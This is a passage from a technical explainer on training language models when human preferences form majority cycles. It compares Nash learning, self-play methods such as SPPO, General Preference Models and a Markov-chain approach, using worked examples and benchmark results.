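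Umer and colleagues trained language models using General Preference Models with different numbers of planes. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 44.2% with one plane and 56.5% with three. One plane can already represent a cycle, so the ability to represent cycles doesn't explain the gain. The researchers suggest that different planes capture different qualities, such as factual accuracy and safety.

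None of these ablations isolates the effect of modeling cycles. One test would be to train a hybrid and then score the benchmark with its reward alone. If accuracy stayed the same, the cyclic term would have helped only during training, if at all. Another test would be to replace the skew-symmetric term with a second reward that has its own prompt-based scale. That model would have almost as many parameters but could not represent a cycle.

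A direct test would use human labels on all three pairs from the same three responses and compare how well each model predicts held-out labels. Modeling cycles may improve predictions only slightly, since in Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, one score per chatbot predicted the votes almost as well as a separate probability for each pair. Cycles between individual responses could be stronger than those between chatbots, but benchmarks with one right answer per prompt can't detect them.

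## What should a language model be trained to do when no response is best?

A majority cycle does little harm if some response outside the cycle beats every response in it. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. Each entry in the table is the probability that people choose the row's response over the column's.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
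| B | 0.49 | | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.54 | 0.49 | | 0.49 |
| D | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | |

Most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no set of rewards can agree with every majority. But D beats each of the other three by majority vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner, so a model that always writes D never loses a majority vote. Bradley-Terry training would also give D the highest reward if every pair were sampled equally often, because D has the highest Borda score (0.52, against 0.507 for C, 0.493 for B and 0.48 for A).

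Without D, whichever of the other three responses the model writes, a majority prefers one of the remaining two. Liu and colleagues prove that if no two responses tie, responses sort into tiers in only one way. Each tier is a single response or a set of responses that form a cycle, and every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one. A developer looking for the best response therefore only has to worry about a cycle in the top tier.

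### Choosing a mixture that no rival beats

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, looks for the best mixture of responses instead of the best single response. It uses a pairwise preference model, so the preferences can contain cycles. Leaving out the penalty for departing from the reference model, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

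Here π is the model in training, π′ is any rival, and *P*(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. A model wins half the time against a copy of itself, so no mixture of responses can guarantee more than half. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some mixture wins at least half the time against any rival. If both models use such a mixture, neither can win more often by switching, so the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium.

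In the running example, 90% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of the three responses in the mixture. To break even against a rival that always writes A, the mixture's gains from C must offset its losses from B. C beats A by 0.1 more than an even split and B loses by 0.4, so 0.1*c* = 0.4*b*. Against a rival that always writes B, the same reasoning gives 0.4*a* = 0.4*c*. The shares are therefore 4/9 for A, 1/9 for B and 4/9 for C. Against a rival that always writes A, this mixture wins with probability

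$$\tfrac49(0.5)+\tfrac19(0.1)+\tfrac49(0.6)=0.5$$

The same calculation gives 0.5 against B and against C, so no rival mixture can win more than half the time either. In this example, a model trained with DPO at β = 0.1 almost always writes A, so a rival that always writes C would beat it 59% of the time.

Each response's share is proportional to the margin of preference between the other two. C gets as large a share as A, although C has the lowest Borda score. B gets a small share because the margin between A and C is small.

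Liu and colleagues prove that, without exact ties, a single response is an equilibrium if and only if it is a Condorcet winner. If a model always writes a response that another response beats, a rival can win more than half the time by always writing the other one. No rival can do this against a Condorcet winner, because it beats every other response. Always writing the Condorcet winner is also the only equilibrium, because any model that sometimes writes something else loses to it more than half the time.

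If there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses, all from the top tier, but not necessarily every response in that tier. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four responses form a cycle and the equilibrium assigns probability 1/3 to each of three responses and zero to the fourth.

A goal can have an optimal policy even when no expected reward expresses it. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) gives the example of a goal that ranks any plan with some chance of an unacceptable event below every plan with none. But the paper's proofs assume transitive preferences between distributions of outcomes, which a majority cycle violates. Nash learning avoids this problem by looking for a mixture of responses that never loses on average, which can exist even when no mixture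 beats all the others.

### Training a model against itself

Nobody can list every possible response and solve for the shares, so developers approximate the equilibrium by having the model compete with itself. SPO and SPPO are two such methods. As Huang and colleagues describe SPPO, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each one would beat the current model's other responses. Training then aims for

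$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}$$

Here *t* is the round number and η is the step size. Responses that beat the current model more often than average become more likely, and the next round starts from the new model.

When preferences form a cycle, a response's win rate changes as the model's shares of each response change. If the running example starts with equal shares, A wins 60% of the time, B 50% and C 40%, so A's share grows. By the time the model writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C wins 54% of the time and A 53%, so C's share starts to grow relative to A's. The shares can keep circling the equilibrium without settling there.

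Huang and colleagues prove convergence for the *average* of the models from all rounds. After *T* rounds with a suitable step size, the most that a rival could gain against this average is proportional to 1/√*T*. In their experiments, as in most work with SPPO, the researchers train for three rounds and test the individual models, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The final model itself usually converges only if training adds an extra penalty for changing the model too much in one round, according to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026). With this penalty, each update requires sampling from a blend of the current model and the reference model, which is hard to do exactly.

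Developers also keep the usual penalty for departing from the reference model, which changes the solution. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes the three responses equally often, the equilibrium in the running example is 51.7% A, 16.5% B and 31.8% C. IPO with the same penalty gives 67% A, 24% B and 9% C, because it scores each response against a fixed model instead of the model in training.

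### Does this training work better than using a reward?

Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several methods, using either a Bradley-Terry reward model or a General Preference Model, which can represent cyclic preferences. General Preference Optimization (GPO) is a self-play method similar to SPPO. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. The win rates are adjusted for length because the judge favours longer answers.

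| Training method | Size of preference model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 2 billion | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| SPPO | 8 billion | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| GPO | 2 billion | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| GPO | 8 billion | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 2 billion | 39.9% | 51.1% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 8 billion | 41.9% | 56.5% |

In all four self-play comparisons, switching to the preference model that can represent cycles lowered the length-adjusted win rate by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Unadjusted win rates rose, but the answers also got longer, by 65% in one case, so the language models may simply have learned to write more.

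The last two rows show a large gain, but they compare two different algorithms. The Bradley-Terry runs used GRPO, while the others used the researchers' own method, General Preference Reinforcement Learning. This method samples eight responses to each prompt and scores each against the other seven, separately in each of the General Preference Model's three planes. It puts the three sets of scores on the same scale before adding them, so no single quality can dominate. A monitor reduces the weight of any plane that starts to account for too much of the variation.

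Most of the gain comes from these features. With a single plane, the larger model's win rate was only 2.3 points above GRPO's. Scaling all the planes together instead of separately lowered the full method's win rate by about 4 points, and switching off the monitor lowered it by 3.7. Rescaling the planes also changes the game, so the method need not approach the equilibrium of the original preferences. The method's success is better evidence for keeping different qualities separate than for Nash learning.

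Huang and colleagues' method, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization, changes the preferences from round to round. It uses their hybrid model, which adds a reward difference to a cyclic term, and gives the two parts these weights in round *t*:

$$\text{reward: }1+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\qquad\qquad\text{cyclic term: }1-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}$$

The idea is to establish general quality first and add the cyclic details later. The main experiments set λ = 1, which makes the weights 2 and 0 in the first round and 1.58 and 0.42 in the third.

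With preference models built on Gemma-2B-it, the dynamic method scored 46.8% on Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4-Turbo. SPPO scored 40.9% with a Bradley-Terry model and 42.1% with a General Preference Model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4o-mini, the dynamic method scored 44.75%, 1.75 points more than SPPO with the same hybrid model at fixed weights. With preference models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the fixed weights scored higher on MT-Bench in the second round, 8.42 to 8.14.

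These gains are weak evidence that training on cycles helps. The dynamic method ignores the cyclic term in the first round and still gives it reduced weight in the third, yet it usually beat the version that gave the term full weight throughout. In a further test on a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-it, SPPO with a Bradley-Terry model raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 38.4% to 48.8%, and the dynamic method raised it to 52.2% at its best. Training with an ordinary reward therefore achieved about three-quarters of the improvement.

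The benchmarks also don't test what Nash learning is for. AlpacaEval measures how often a model beats one fixed opponent, and an equilibrium model may do worse at that than a model trained to beat that opponent. A direct test would train a rival to beat each finished model and ask people whose responses they prefer. The equilibrium model should lose to its rival by less than the other models lose to theirs.

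### Moving from each response to a better one

Koriyama and Liang propose replacing the game with a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the current state. Starting from a response *x*, it draws the next response *y* with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{U(x,y)}$$

*U*(*x*, *y*) increases with the probability that people prefer *y* to *x*. For example, it can be the log odds of that preference. The trained model should write each response as often as the chain visits it in the long run.

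The table compares this with the other approaches in the running example, using log odds, a penalty of β = 1 and a reference model that writes the three responses equally often. The reward in the first row is each response's average log odds against the reference model.

| Training target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with penalty | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| Nash equilibrium with penalty | 51% | 21% | 28% |
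| Markov chain | 44% | 28% | 28% |

Both alternatives produce C more often than the reward solution does, because C beats A, the most common response. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the cyclic component is small, the chain and the equilibrium are almost identical, and both equal the reward solution plus the same small correction. The first step of either method gives approximately the reward solution, and the second adds nearly all of the correction. A developer would therefore gain little from a third step when cycles are weak.

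The chain also settles faster when the cycle is weak. For a cycle of three with a cycle sum of 0.6, each step removes at least 80% of the remaining distance to the long-run shares. For the running example, with a cycle sum of 4.8, the guaranteed reduction is only about 4% per step.

The chain lets a user ask for something better than the current response. Suppose three groups have Condorcet's circular rankings and a user wants one particular response. Independent draws from the Nash mixture take three attempts on average to produce it. A chain that always moves to the response most people prefer to the current one goes round the cycle and takes two on average. Koriyama and Liang have not yet tested the method on a language model.

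### Worst cases and average preferences

Koriyama and Liang object that Nash learning is pessimistic, because it optimizes against a rival that exploits every weakness. Suppose the reference model in the running example writes the three responses equally often. A model that always writes A beats the reference model 60% of the time, but the Nash mixture without a penalty beats it only 50% of the time, so people comparing the two directly would see no improvement from training. However, the mixture wins at least 50% of the time against any rival, while the model that always writes A loses to C 60% of the time. That protection is worth having if users can easily switch to a competitor's model, but less so if the alternative is the old version.

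A mixture also gives different answers to the same question. Two runs of the unpenalised Nash model in the running example would produce different responses 59% of the time, which may be welcome for a poem but unacceptable for medical advice. Defenders of Nash learning can reply that the model mixes only when no response has majority support against all the others, which should be rare for questions with a right answer. But the guarantee applies only before the model picks a response, so a user who has received A and then sees C will still probably prefer C.

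A small error in estimating a close majority can also change the equilibrium a lot. In the table of four responses, people choose D over C 51% of the time, and the equilibrium is to write only D. If the estimate were 49%, the equilibrium would be to write C half the time, B and D a quarter of the time each, and never A. Reliably telling a 51% preference from an even split takes about 20,000 labels on that pair, so noise could easily determine which solution a developer gets.

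The penalty for departing from the reference model reduces this sensitivity. Suppose there are only two responses and the reference model writes them equally often. Without a penalty, raising the preference for one response from 49% to 51% raises its share of the model's output from 0 to 100%. With a penalty of β = 0.1, its share rises only from 47.5% to 52.5%. Koriyama and Liang prove more generally that, for both the penalised equilibrium and the Markov chain, the change in the model's output is at most a constant times the largest error in the estimated preferences. But the constant can grow with the cyclic component, and weakening the penalty magnifies the effect of the errors.

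Nash learning may also need a wider range of comparisons than reward-based training. Suppose people choose A and B equally often, and a developer has unlimited labels on that pair but none on C. If A beats C two-thirds of the time and C always beats B, always writing A is safe, because no rival beats it more than half the time. If the roles of A and B are reversed, always writing B is safe instead. The developer's labels are identical in both cases. The best hedge is to write A and B a quarter of the time each and C half the time, but some rival still beats this mix 58% of the time.

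Under a Bradley-Terry model, A and B would have equal rewards, so a developer choosing between them could pick either without knowing anything about C. With general preferences, the data must also cover responses that could beat the chosen one. Self-play can generate these responses during training, but the preference model must then compare responses unlike those in its training data.

The strongest disagreement is over whether avoiding defeat is the right goal. In the earlier 51–49 example, a model trained with Nash learning and no penalty always writes A, which 49% of people rank last, while B has the higher Borda score. Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. In this example A is the Condorcet winner, so the output doesn't reflect the minority's preferences at all.

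But B's lead depends entirely on C. If people compare only A and B, A wins by 51% to 49% on either criterion. Adding a poor response to the comparisons can therefore change which good response a reward model scores higher. Adding one that loses to everything in the top tier can't change the unpenalised equilibrium, because the equilibrium uses only responses from that tier.

A developer who prefers the majority's choice can also get it with a reward. Training on the majority's preference for each pair, as Xiao and colleagues propose, amounts to using the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. Nash learning gives a different result only when the top tier is a cycle. In a top tier of three, the Copeland rule gives every response the same score, while the Nash equilibrium depends on the size of each majority.

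If the cycle comes from groups with different rankings, a developer may be able to do better by tailoring responses to each group. With Condorcet's three equal groups, the Nash mixture gives each user their first, second and last choice equally often. A model given the user's group, or trained to find it out with a question, could give each user their first choice every time.
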